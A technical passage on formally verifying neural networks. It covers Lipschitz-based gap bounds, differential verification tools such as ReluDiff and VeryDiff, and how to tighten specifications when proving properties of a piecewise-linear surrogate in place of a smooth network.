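LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number and adds the results. It searches for the multipliers that give the smallest proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The weights enter this matrix with their signs, so the method can use cancellation between positive and negative terms, which is lost when the weights are replaced by their absolute values.

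The matrix grows with the number of layers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews ways to reduce the computation. One of them, ECLipsE, solves a sequence of small problems instead of one large one, and in experiments its bounds have been nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

Those methods give global constants, valid for every possible input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend ECLipsE to an input region in the form of a ball. At each layer, their algorithm performs these steps:

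1. Bound how fast each neuron's preactivation can change with the network's input.
2. Multiply that bound by the radius of the ball, and add and subtract the result from the preactivation at the centre. This gives the neuron's range.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that range.
4. Use these limits in a small semidefinite program, and pass the result to the next layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing the slope limits never makes the optimal semidefinite bound worse. In their experiments, as the ball shrank, the estimates approached the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, and no valid bound can be smaller than that norm. Their theory also covers any run of consecutive layers and any selection of inputs and outputs, so it is suitable for the constants Lᵢ or for the sensitivity weight of a single neuron.

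The method's ranges describe f, but during the layer-by-layer conversion in a transfer, the later layers receive slightly altered values, so the ranges need widening by the errors already introduced. The explicit formula for tanh is also wrong. The paper's general rule correctly takes the largest slope in the range, but the formula uses only the slope at the endpoint closer to zero. On [−1, 1] it gives 0.42, although the slope at 0 is 1. Whenever the range contains zero, the upper limit on the slope must be 1.

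Using Euclidean length can also loosen the bound. If all 256 neurons of a layer have error e, their error vector has length 16e. When the output depends mainly on a few of those neurons, the plain recursion can give a smaller bound. Treating neurons individually avoids this problem but requires more calculations.

For small ReLU networks, the mixed-integer methods described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* can compute exact local Lipschitz constants. These methods apply here if the engineer converts f into g starting from the output layer, because the layers after each change then already belong to g. CLEVER, a popular estimator based on sampled gradients, gives no formal certificate, according to the same work, so its values cannot be used in a gap bound.

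### Dividing a fixed number of pieces among neurons

More pieces reduce the activation errors but give the verifier more cases. If the engineer can afford B pieces in total, the sensitivity weights show where they do most good. Consider two tanh neurons, both with range [0, 1], whose sensitivity weights are 8 and 1. With equally spaced chords, their contributions to δ are:

| Pieces | Activation error | Contribution at weight 8 | Contribution at weight 1 |
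|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0817 | 0.654 | 0.0817 |
| 2 | 0.0233 | 0.186 | 0.0233 |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.081 | 0.0101 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.048 | 0.0060 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0.031 | 0.0038 |

With six pieces, an equal split between the two neurons gives δ = 0.081 + 0.010 = 0.091. Using four pieces for the first neuron and two for the second reduces δ to 0.048 + 0.023 = 0.071. Moving one more piece to the first neuron raises δ to 0.112, because it leaves the second neuron with a single chord, which fits poorly enough to add a large error despite that neuron's small weight.

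Schwartz and colleagues recognise this as a *multiple-choice knapsack problem*, in which one must pick exactly one item from each of several groups to maximise total value while keeping total weight within a limit. Here each neuron is a group, and each possible number of pieces is an item. An item's weight is its number of pieces, and its value is minus its contribution to δ. The errors come from the table that their dynamic program produces for each activation.

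The general problem is NP-hard, but the weights here are small whole numbers, which makes a second dynamic program practical. It goes through the neurons one at a time and, for each number of pieces still available, stores the smallest total contribution the remaining neurons can achieve. Its running time is proportional to the budget times the number of neurons times the number of choices per neuron. Schwartz and colleagues instead solved the allocation as an integer program, and in their experiments this usually gave narrower output ranges than an equal split.

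There is also a rule of thumb. With N equal pieces on a range of width w, the chord formula gives an error of about w²M/(8N²). Minimising the weighted sum of these errors for a fixed total number of pieces makes each neuron's share proportional to

(S·M·w²)^(1/3).

A neuron with eight times the sensitivity weight should therefore get about twice as many pieces, as in the table. The width of a neuron's range can matter more than its weight. In the running example, the third neuron has the largest sensitivity weight but by far the narrowest range, so the rule gives it less than half as many pieces as the first neuron.

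The allocation needs no proof. If the weights are only roughly right, some pieces go to the wrong neurons, but δ is still valid as long as the final calculation uses proved errors and proved slopes. Schwartz and colleagues rely on this when they note that the knapsack needs only the relative sizes of the weights.

### Starting from a permitted output error

One can also start from an output error that the application can tolerate and ask how large each activation error may be. Manino, Magri and colleagues (2023) answer this question in *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with a method called LiGAR. They study inference on encrypted data, where polynomials have to replace ReLUs and higher degrees require more computation. LiGAR searches for the smallest total degree that keeps the output error below a chosen δ.

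As in the later method of Kern and colleagues, a forward pass adds a bounded error term to every activation's output and computes bounds on the preactivations. A backward pass then uses the network's derivatives to bound Lᵢ, the rate at which the output can change with the i-th error term. Working with derivatives can preserve cancellation. Suppose a neuron feeds two tanh neurons with weight 1 each, and the output is their difference. Absolute weights give the first neuron a sensitivity weight of 2. But if both tanh slopes lie between 0.42 and 1, their difference lies between −0.58 and 0.58, so the true sensitivity is at most 0.58.

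LiGAR approximates the degree needed for an error εᵢ as Cᵢ/εᵢ, where Cᵢ depends on the neuron's range. Minimising the total degree subject to Σ Lᵢεᵢ ≤ δ gives

εᵢ = δ·√(Cᵢ/Lᵢ) / Σⱼ √(CⱼLⱼ),

as long as no error reaches the limit set for it. A neuron whose errors matter four times as much is allowed half the error. For chords, whose error falls with the square of the number of pieces, the same calculation makes the permitted error proportional to Lᵢ^(−2/3).

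Lᵢ and the ranges depend on how far the error terms may vary, which is also what the method must determine. LiGAR therefore starts with wide limits on the error terms, computes an allocation, tightens the limits around it and repeats. Each allocation stays within the limits for which its Lipschitz constants are valid. In the experiments, LiGAR converged after 20 to 30 rounds.

Manino and colleagues tested LiGAR on a network for handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The input region consisted of balls around 1,000 training images, with radii from 0 to 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the permitted output error was 0.01. Accuracy on the test set did not change. The largest errors they observed were about 14 to 2,000 times smaller than the permitted error. At radii 0 and 0.1 the factor was 14 to 79, although the paper describes the difference as two orders of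 magnitude or more.

These figures suggest that the bound is very conservative, but they don't measure its slack exactly, because the worst input may not have been among the images tested. Manino and colleagues also had to test a network with added error terms instead of actual polynomials, because high-degree polynomials caused numerical problems. They still consider the conservatism a major obstacle to using worst-case methods for private inference. The Lipschitz constants were tight for the last few layers and became steadily looser towards the input, so the early layers received the strictest error limits.

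Kern and colleagues also note that LiGAR chooses polynomial degrees without constructing the polynomials and only handles ReLU networks. ZonoPoly, a later method, does construct them and can prove tighter bounds, but it is also restricted to ReLU. Applying LiGAR's allocation to a smooth network therefore requires replacing its cost formula and derivative bounds with versions for the activation in use.

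## Bounding the gap by analysing both networks together

The Lipschitz recursion tracks only the size, not the sign, of each difference between f and g, so it adds up the sizes of errors that partly cancel. *Differential verification* analyses two networks together, layer by layer, and bounds the signed difference between corresponding neurons. It was developed to compare a trained network with a compressed copy that has the same activations but different weights. In a transfer, only the activations differ, which simplifies one part of the calculation but rules out most existing tools.

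### Why two separate output ranges are not enough

An ordinary verifier can bound the outputs of f and g separately, and subtracting the two ranges gives a valid bound on the gap, but it is usually far too wide. In the running example, the exact output ranges are [−0.860, 0] for f and [−0.845, 0] for g, so subtraction only shows that g − f lies between −0.845 and 0.860. The true difference never exceeds 0.0535. Tighter ranges can't help, because these are already exact. The bound is loose because subtraction ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input, so it can pair f's value at x = −0.88 with g's value at x = 1.

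When a network f is compared with itself, the difference is zero everywhere, but subtracting the exact range of f from itself gives a bound of ±0.860. The wider range from interval arithmetic gives ±2.30.

As a test, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, joined two copies of the same ReLU network into one network that computes the difference between their outputs, then gave it to two verifiers designed for single networks. DeepPoly could not prove that the difference was small in any amount of time, and ReluVal reached its time limit after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

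The joined network has a single shared input, so the verifiers started with the information that subtraction loses. They lost it at the activations, because each tool encloses an activation in the first copy and the matching activation in the second copy separately, which lets the two enclosure errors vary independently. Paulsen and colleagues work through an example with two inputs, comparing a small network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the networks' separate ranges puts the difference in [−25.76, 22.93], and joining the networks narrows this only to [−21.36, 19.13]. One pass of ReluDiff gives [−0.53, 6.81].

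### The difference through one layer

Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the same layer in two networks, and let d = y₁ − y₂. If the next layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁ in one network and W₂ and b₂ in the other, the preactivations differ by

Δ = W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term propagates the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the difference the new layer introduces. The identity follows from substituting y₂ + d for y₁ in W₁y₁ + b₁ and subtracting W₂y₂ + b₂.

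The surrogate has the same weights and biases as f, so the last two terms vanish and

Δ = Wd.

This step is exact, and it doesn't depend on the values of the neurons. Unlike in the Lipschitz recursion, W keeps its signs here.

The activations come next. Take the difference as g minus f, so that a neuron receives ẑ in g and z = ẑ − Δ in f. Its outputs differ by

σ̂(ẑ) − σ(ẑ − Δ) = [σ̂(ẑ) − σ(ẑ)] + [σ(ẑ) − σ(ẑ − Δ)].

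The first bracket is the activation error at ẑ. The second is the change in the smooth activation when its input moves by Δ, which equals Δ times the slope of σ at some point between the two inputs. The Lipschitz recursion uses the same split but takes absolute values immediately.

For two identical networks, both brackets are zero at every neuron. The difference starts at zero and stays there, which is why a differential method passes the test so quickly.

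### What each tool added

ReluDiff stores the difference at each neuron mostly as an interval. If the final interval is too wide, the tool checks some sample inputs for a counterexample, then halves part of the input region and repeats the analysis. It uses the difference between the two networks' gradients to choose which input to split. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and no other tool proved more than 413.

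An interval has fixed lower and upper limits, so it loses the connection between the difference and its causes. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) introduces a tool that keeps more of that connection in two ways. The tool treats ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n) as a surface over the two variables n and Δ and encloses it between tilted planes, where ReluDiff uses horizontal ones. It also gives some hidden neurons a new symbolic variable that stands for their difference. If that variable later reaches another neuron by two routes with opposite signs, the contributions cancel. New variables add computation time, and too many can reduce the benefit, so the tool uses heuristics to decide where to add them.

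On a second small network with rounded weights, the bounds narrow as follows:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Tilted planes and a symbolic variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Paulsen and Wang report that, across 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate. The tool handles only ReLU, and they leave sigmoid and tanh to future work.

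Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues extended the approach to smooth activations with DiffRNN (2020), a tool for recurrent networks, which process sequences and commonly use sigmoid and tanh. DiffRNN puts linear bounds on the nonlinear differences and uses an SMT solver to prove that the bounds are valid. It still compares networks with the same activations.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, which replaces intervals and planes with *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes a set of possible values by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. A quantity's lower limit is its centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its noise coefficients, and its upper limit is the centre plus that sum. Linear layers map zonotopes exactly, but nonlinear activations need an approximation,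 whose error is represented by a new noise variable.

The running example shows how this works for a difference. T differs from tanh by at most 0.0233 at the first neuron, in either direction, so the difference there is

d₁ = 0.0233ν₁,

where ν₁ is a noise variable. The second neuron receives only inputs between 0 and 1, where T is never above tanh. Its difference therefore lies between −0.0233 and 0:

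d₂ = −0.0117 + 0.0117ν₂.

The third neuron's preactivation difference is

Δ = 0.6(d₁ − d₂) = 0.0070 + 0.0140ν₁ − 0.0070ν₂,

which lies between −0.0140 and 0.0280. If ν₁ also reached this neuron by another route, its two multiples would combine before the tool took absolute values.

VeryDiff uses one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them, and all three share noise variables. Each ReLU in a pair can be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine combinations. VeryDiff adds a new noise variable to the difference zonotope in only three of them.

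Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several verifiers on networks and their pruned copies. The task was to prove that no output differs by more than a given tolerance:

| Tool | Proofs, collision-avoidance networks | Proofs, digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |

Of these, α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers applied to joined networks, and NNEquiv compares networks without tracking their difference. In a separate comparison on the slightly different property that NeuroDiff checks, VeryDiff proved 169 cases to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 to its 410. With its differential analysis turned off, VeryDiff proved less than a tenth as many cases on the digit networks, so most of the gain there comes from tracking the difference.

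None of these figures comes from a pair like f and g. A transfer needs a tool that allows a different activation in each network, and most of them don't:

| Tool | Activations it compares | Usable for f and g? |
|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff, NeuroDiff, VeryDiff | ReLU in both networks | no |
| DiffRNN | sigmoid and tanh in both networks | no |
| ZonoPoly | ReLU against a polynomial | no |
| VeryDiff as extended by Kern and colleagues | smooth function against a polynomial | after a small change |

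### A smooth activation against its replacement

Kern and colleagues needed to compare a GELU network with one that uses polynomials. Their Theorem 4.2 uses two parallel lines to bound the difference between the outputs of a pair of activations. It builds on RaVeN, a tool that Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced in 2024 to compare several runs of the same network.

If σ has slopes between s₁ and s₂ on an interval containing both ẑ and z, then σ(ẑ) − σ(ẑ − Δ) equals sΔ for some s between s₁ and s₂. Plotted against Δ, the possible values fill two wedges that meet at the origin. RaVeN bounds the wedges from above and below with straight lines. VeryDiff needs parallel lines, so Kern and colleagues use two lines with the average slope of RaVeN's two lines, placed far enough apart to enclose them both. They then widen the band by the largest error of the replacement.

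If Δ lies between −D and D, the result is

αΔ − r ≤ σ̂(ẑ) − σ(ẑ − Δ) ≤ αΔ + r,

with α = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and r = (s₂ − s₁)D/2 + e.

The term αΔ keeps the sign and noise variables of the earlier difference, and only r needs a new noise variable. The less the slope varies, the smaller r is, and where σ is nearly straight, r is only slightly larger than e.

The theorem also gives shifts for ranges of Δ that are not symmetric about zero, but the printed formula for them has a sign error. Suppose Δ runs from −1 to 3 and the slopes from 0 to 1. Leaving out e, the printed upper line is 0.5Δ + 1, which is 2.5 at Δ = 3. A function with slope 1 changes by 3 when Δ = 3, so the line is too low. The formula also fails if the range of Δ doesn't contain zero. A safe replacement is the symmetric formula with D set to the larger absolute value of the two limits of Δ. The slope s differs from α by at most (s₂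 − s₁)/2, so sΔ differs from αΔ by at most (s₂ − s₁)D/2, whatever the range of Δ. Kern and colleagues publish their code, so anyone who uses it can check which version of the formula it contains.

The theorem is stated for polynomials, but the only property of the polynomial p that its proof uses is that p(ẑ) lies within e of σ(ẑ) throughout the preactivation range of the polynomial network. The same bound should therefore hold for a piecewise-linear replacement. This is an inference from the proof, and the paper doesn't claim or test it. To apply the bound, an engineer would replace the polynomial's error with the chords' proved error and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

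As in the Lipschitz recursion, the slope limits have to hold over the ranges of both networks. For tanh, the slope is smallest at the end of the interval further from 0. GELU is less simple because its slope has a minimum of about −0.129 at −√2, rises to a maximum of about 1.129 at √2, and then falls back towards 1. Kern and colleagues point out that it is enough to compute the slope at the two ends of the interval and at whichever of ±√2 lie between them.

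They also tighten the preactivation ranges for the polynomial network by computing them with both zonotopes and a single-network verifier, then keeping the tighter limit on each side. This helps because zonotopes tend to give wider ranges than the best single-network verifiers. With accurate polynomials, the resulting bounds can be very small. For a GELU network with four layers of 256 neurons, the verified gap was about 0.0003 on outputs that run from about −19 to 25.

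### The running example

At the third neuron, Δ lies between −0.0140 and 0.0280. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the second bracket stays within the same limits. The first bracket lies between 0 and 0.0141, because the neuron's inputs are never positive and T is never below tanh there. Adding the brackets and doubling gives

−0.028 ≤ g(x) − f(x) ≤ 0.084.

The upper limit on g − f is no better than the 0.084 from the Lipschitz recursion with a separate error for each neuron. The lower limit does improve, since g is never more than 0.028 below f. The specification y ≥ −0.85 depends on the upper limit, because the risk is that g is higher than f, but a specification with an upper limit on y would need a margin of only 0.028.

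Splitting the input region improves the bound further. For each part, the calculation below uses exact preactivation ranges and recomputes the slopes and errors:

| Method | Input region | Lower limit of g − f | Upper limit of g − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz recursion, same e for all neurons | whole | −0.103 | 0.103 |
| Lipschitz recursion, separate errors | whole | −0.084 | 0.084 |
| Lipschitz recursion, separate errors | eight equal parts | −0.069 | 0.069 |
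| Signed differences | whole | −0.028 | 0.084 |
| Signed differences | split at −0.5 and 0 | −0.028 | 0.060 |
| Signed differences | eight equal parts | −0.028 | 0.057 |
| True difference | | about −0.005 | about 0.0535 |

With eight parts, the signed method gives δ = 0.057, a little over half the original bound of 0.103 and within 7% of the largest gap. Using more parts brings the bound closer to that gap. But the recursion with the slopes of tanh stays above 0.061 however finely the engineer splits the region, because near x = 0.3 it adds two first-layer errors that the network subtracts.

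### When the signs matter

Read as a plain interval, the theorem gives a familiar result. If σ is increasing and Δ lies between −D and D, the largest possible difference after the activation is

αD + (s₂ − s₁)D/2 + e = s₂D + e,

which is exactly the Lipschitz step with the steepest local slope. A differential method that stores only symmetric intervals therefore gains nothing at the activations. It gains from one-sided errors, as in the running example, or from noise variables that cancel in later layers.

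Such a cancellation occurs in the earlier example, where one neuron feeds two tanh neurons and the next layer subtracts their outputs. With slopes between 0.42 and 1, each tanh output differs between the two networks by 0.71Δ ± (0.29D + e). The subtraction cancels the 0.71Δ terms, so the resulting difference is at most 0.58D + 2e in size. LiGAR's derivative bounds give the same factor of 0.58, but the differential method needs no separate backward pass.

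Cancellation can accumulate over many layers. Network B from the comparison of Lipschitz bounds has the weight rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) in every layer. If every activation has slopes between 0.9 and 1, following the differences with noise variables gives these bounds, in multiples of e:

| Layers | Recursion | Spectral norms | Noise variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
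| 20 | 20 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Two layers of this network together halve every difference, and the noise variables preserve the signs needed to show this. If the slopes range from 0.42 to 1 instead, the bound after 20 layers rises to 4.8, about the same as the bound from the spectral norms. In network A, all weights are positive, so nothing can cancel, and the noise variables give exactly the same bounds as the recursion.

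So the differential method is worth the extra work when weights of opposite sign carry related errors to the same neuron, when the slopes don't vary much over each preactivation range, or when the errors are one-sided and only one direction matters. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, so some cancellation is likely, but the amount depends on the network and the region. If all the errors push the output the same way, as they do near x = −0.88, the method can't improve on the recursion.

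The recursion is still the better starting point. It takes little compute, and its sensitivity weights show which neurons need more pieces. If an activation error changes, the engineer can often update the recursion's bound by changing one term in a sum, whereas a differential analysis must be rerun from that layer onward. A sensible order is to choose the pieces with the recursion and then, if its bound is too large for the specification, run the differential analysis on the finished surrogate.

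### Limits

Deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a tolerance of each other, called *ε-equivalence*, is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as verifying a single ReLU network. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case to prove that none exists. Many instances can still be easy when the two networks share weights and the analysis follows both in step. This result covers only ReLU networks. For a smooth f, exact comparison may also depend on open questions about the exponential function.

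A gap bound doesn't have to be exact, so an engineer can stop splitting as soon as δ is small enough. VeryDiff is not guaranteed to be complete, because it splits only the input region and not the cases of individual ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues expect its advantage to shrink as the networks differ more and as approximations accumulate over the layers. Kern and colleagues also expect loose bounds on much deeper networks.

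Bounding the difference doesn't help prove some properties, such as that two classifiers always give the same class the highest output. Suppose the bound allows the top class's lead over another class to be 0.06 smaller in the second classifier than in the first. Where the first classifier's lead is less than 0.06, the bound can't rule out that the second picks the other class. Such near-ties occur wherever the first classifier's decision changes within the region. In the experiments of Teuber and colleagues, tracking the difference made proofs of equal top class slower, and they argue that the same limit applies to any differential method.

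Their remedy is to require agreement only where the first classifier is confident. If its softmax probability for a class is at least p, with p between 0.5 and 1, that class's output before the softmax exceeds every other by at least ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.2 for p = 0.9. If each output can differ by up to δ between the networks, the top output may fall by δ while another rises by δ, so the classifiers are certain to agree when the lead is larger than 2δ. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Transferring a proof works the same way, with g as the first classifier. The verifier proves a lead of more than 2δ in g, and f can't reverse that lead because its outputs are within δ of g's.

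Joining f and g into one network that outputs g − f is still an option if no differential tool fits. This roughly doubles the number of neurons, and the verifier must use splitting to recover information that a differential method gets from the shared weights. Habeeb and Prabhakar argued in 2024 that joined networks are less inefficient than earlier work suggested. Teuber and colleagues retested this and found that specialised tools still proved more when the weights were similar. On the digit networks, however, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples while VeryDiff found 62, probably because α,β-CROWN searches for them with adversarial attacks.

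For a smooth f, the joined network needs a verifier that handles both smooth activations and ReLUs, as GenBaB does. But an engineer could also use such a verifier to try to prove the original specification directly on f, which has half as many neurons as the joined network. Joining the networks makes sense mainly when one gap bound will serve many specifications over the same input region, because the engineer then does the difficult comparison once and checks each specification with the faster piecewise-linear verifier.

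## Tightening the specification by the gap

The *margin* is how much we tighten a specification when proving it for the surrogate, so that the original specification holds for the smooth network. For a single limit such as y ≥ c, the margin is δ. Specifications for networks with several outputs take other forms, and their margins depend on how the outputs appear in them.

### The margin for each kind of condition

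A linear inequality has the form aᵀy ≥ c, where a is a vector of coefficients, one per output. Suppose aᵀf(x) and aᵀg(x) never differ by more than m over the input region. If the verifier proves aᵀg(x) ≥ c + m, then aᵀf(x) ≥ c. The other conditions are combinations of such inequalities, and each inequality gets its own margin:

| Condition on f | What the verifier must prove about g |
|---|---|
| One inequality: aᵀy ≥ c | aᵀy ≥ c + m |
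| Safe polytope: aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ for every i | aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ − mᵢ for every i |
| Unsafe polytope: the inequalities aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ never all hold | the inequalities aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ + mᵢ never all hold |
| Classification: class k has the highest score | yₖ − yⱼ > mₖⱼ for every other class j |

If the engineer knows only a gap bound δᵢ for each output i, then m = Σ|aᵢ|δᵢ is a valid margin. The Lipschitz recursion or a differential analysis can also bound the gap in aᵀy directly, by treating aᵀy as the output of a network whose last layer has the single weight row aᵀW. This margin is usually smaller because weights can partly cancel in aᵀW before the calculation takes absolute values.

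For example, let the last hidden layer have two neurons, h₁ and h₂, each differing by at most 0.01 between f and g. The outputs are y₁ = 3h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = 2h₁ − h₂, with gap bounds 0.04 and 0.03. The specification y₁ ≥ y₂ depends only on y₁ − y₂ = h₁ + 2h₂, which differs by at most 0.03 between f and g, so a margin of 0.03 is enough. Adding the two output bounds gives a margin of 0.07, and using one δ of 0.04 for both outputs gives 0.08.

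The same tightening applies to classification. A direct bound on the change in yₖ − yⱼ is never larger than the general margin of 2δ if both come from the same recursion, and it can differ between rival classes.

A polytope is a set with flat faces, one for each inequality, and tightening moves every face inward by the margin. If the set is thinner than twice the margin, the tightened set is empty. With a margin of 0.06, the condition 0.4 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 becomes 0.46 ≤ y ≤ 0.44, which no surrogate can satisfy. An engineer can check for this before running the verifier.

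For an unsafe set, the faces move outward, which can enlarge the set more than necessary at sharp corners. Suppose the outputs differ by at most δ in Euclidean distance. If two faces meet at 20 degrees, moving each outward by δ pushes the corner out by 5.8δ. A proof for the larger set still transfers, but it is harder to get. Adding a face that just touches the original corner, and moving it outward by δ too, cuts off most of the excess.

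The one-sided limits on g − f from a differential analysis can serve directly as margins.

### Refine or refute

A failed proof for g has two possible causes: f may violate the specification, or the margin may be too large. The following loop distinguishes them:

1. Compute the margins and tighten the specification.
2. Run the complete verifier on g with the tightened specification. If it finds a proof, f has the property.
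3. If not, take the input where g violates the tightened specification most, and evaluate f there. If f violates the original specification, the property is false.
4. Otherwise refine the surrogate, or split the input region and set aside the parts that already have a proof. Return to step 1.

Such loops are older than most verification tools. Schwartz and colleagues describe one by Pulina and Tacchella, who divide the range of each activation into equal-width intervals and narrow them when a proof fails. Schwartz and colleagues' own method doesn't include refinement, but they note that they could add it by raising the total number of pieces.

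For the specification y ≥ −0.90 in the running example, the recursion gives a gap bound of 4.4e ≈ 0.1025 at spacing 0.5, so the verifier must prove g(x) ≥ −0.7975. The proof fails because g(−1) = −0.8447. However, f(−1) = −0.8552 satisfies the specification, so the result is undecided. At spacing 0.25, the verifier must prove g(x) ≥ −0.8735. The minimum of g is now −0.8494, so the proof succeeds and y ≥ −0.90 holds for f.

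The false specification y ≥ −0.85 fails in the first round, and evaluating f at x = −1 refutes it. A harder case is y ≥ −0.858, which is false by only 0.002. At spacings 0.5 and 0.25, the worst input of g is x = −1, where f satisfies the limit. At spacing 0.125, the worst input moves to x = −0.875, where f is about −0.8598, and the loop ends with a refutation. A few steps of gradient descent on f, starting from x = −1, would have found the violation in the first round. Such a search takes little time, so it is worth trying before each refinement.

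The *undecided band* contains the cases where the surrogate's slack is smaller than the gap bound and nobody has found a counterexample for f. For specifications of the form y ≥ c, it is an interval of limits c:

| Spacing | Proved for c up to | Refuted for c above | Width of the undecided band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.947 | −0.855 | 0.092 |
| 0.25 | −0.876 | −0.855 | 0.021 |
| 0.125 | −0.864 | −0.860 | 0.004 |

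The band is at most 2δ wide, because its lower end is δ below the minimum of g, and f is at most δ above that minimum at the input where g attains it.

Comparing δ with the actual gap at the worst input helps in choosing what to do in step 4. If the two are close, the surrogate needs more pieces. At spacing 0.5, the actual gap at x = −1 is only 0.011, about a tenth of δ, so a tighter bound may be enough. Splitting the region at x = −0.75 proves y ≥ −0.90 without adding breakpoints. On the left part, the recursion with recomputed ranges, slopes and errors gives a bound of 0.047, so the surrogate must stay above −0.853, and it does. On the right part, the whole-region bound with separate errors, 0.084, is enough, because it requires g to stay above −0.816 and g never falls below −0.807.

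### When the loop ends

Suppose f satisfies y ≥ c with slack s, so its minimum is c + s. The minimum of g is then at least c + s − δ. The proof succeeds if the minimum of g is at least c + δ, which is guaranteed when δ ≤ s/2.

Suppose f violates the limit by v, so that its minimum is c − v. The minimum of g is then at most c − v + δ. At the input that minimizes g, f is at most c − v + 2δ, which is below c when δ < v/2. So the loop ends once the gap bound is less than half the slack or half the violation, provided refinement can make δ as small as needed and each verification run finishes.

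The second half of the argument requires the worst input of g, but many verifiers stop at the first counterexample to the tightened specification. f may satisfy the original specification at every round's counterexample, even if it violates that specification elsewhere. A second query that searches for an input with g(x) < c − δ fixes this. Any such input is a counterexample for f, because f(x) ≤ g(x) + δ < c, and one exists whenever v > 2δ.

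With zero slack, the loop may never end. In the running example, we can prove y ≤ 0 for f directly, because x never exceeds 0.5x + 0.5 on [−1, 1] and tanh is increasing. The two expressions are equal at x = 1, so f(1) = 0. The verifier would have to prove g(x) ≤ −δ, but g(1) is also 0, so the proof fails at every spacing. No counterexample exists either, so refinement continues indefinitely.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, built this kind of limit into a definition. Their δ is a tolerance that the user chooses, called τ here to keep it apart from the gap bound. Given a condition on variables with bounded ranges, a δ-complete procedure returns one of two answers:

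- *unsat*: no values satisfy the condition.
- *δ-sat*: some values satisfy the condition after it has been relaxed by τ.

Both answers can be true at once, and then the procedure may return either. This freedom makes the problem decidable even for conditions with exponentials and sines, for which exact answers may be impossible. Gao and colleagues prove this with a grid. For an equation p(x) = 0, they place the grid points so densely that p changes by less than τ/4 between any input and a nearby grid point. They then compute p at each grid point with an error below τ/8. If some computed value is below τ/2 in absolute value, the relaxed equation has a solution. Otherwise, |p| is at least 3τ/8 at every grid point and at least τ/8 everywhere, so the original equation has no solution.

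One round of the transfer loop has the same structure. Let the condition be that a counterexample exists, meaning an input x with f(x) < c. If the proof for the tightened surrogate succeeds, the answer is *unsat*. If it fails, it produces an input with g(x) < c + δ, and so f(x) < c + 2δ, which corresponds to *δ-sat* with tolerance τ = 2δ. An engineer who sets the smallest useful tolerance in advance can stop refining when τ reaches it and report the result as undecided at that tolerance.

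Gao and colleagues argue that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is a good reason to accept the undecided band in a transfer, since rounding in the deployed function would use up a very small slack anyway, but it doesn't justify reporting the property as false.

Gao and colleagues also show that, under mild technical conditions, their version is NP-complete for functions such as exponentials and sines. Verifying smooth networks to within a small error is NP-complete too, and according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* it remains so even for networks only six neurons wide.

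### Pieces against margin

Halving the spacing of the chords divides the gap bound by about four but doubles the number of pieces per neuron. The surrogate in the running example goes from four linear pieces to nine. In a network with n neurons whose ranges span many pieces, the number of combinations of pieces can grow by a factor of 2ⁿ. Because δ must be less than half the slack, a property with a hundredth of the slack needs about ten times as many pieces per neuron.

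Reducing the gap tenfold takes about three times as many chords, compared with ten times as many constant steps. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) encloses activations between constant steps, so its gap shrinks only in proportion to the step width. That is still enough to close the undecided band in the limit.

A coarse surrogate can take longer to verify than a finer one. A branch-and-bound verifier can discard a subproblem once its lower bound reaches the required limit. A coarse surrogate has fewer pieces, but its larger margin raises that limit, so the verifier may have to split more subproblems before it can discard them. An intermediate spacing is often best, and the practical way to find it is to time a few typical specifications. Refining only the neurons that contribute most to δ, or splitting only the part of the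 region that lacks a proof, keeps the search smaller than halving the spacing everywhere. Another option is to replace the single margin with a separate error variable for each neuron.

### Verifying a smaller network and lifting the result

Researchers have also used this approach to verify a smaller network in place of a large one. The experiments below use ReLU networks, and the gap comes from removing neurons instead of replacing curves, but the margin works the same way.

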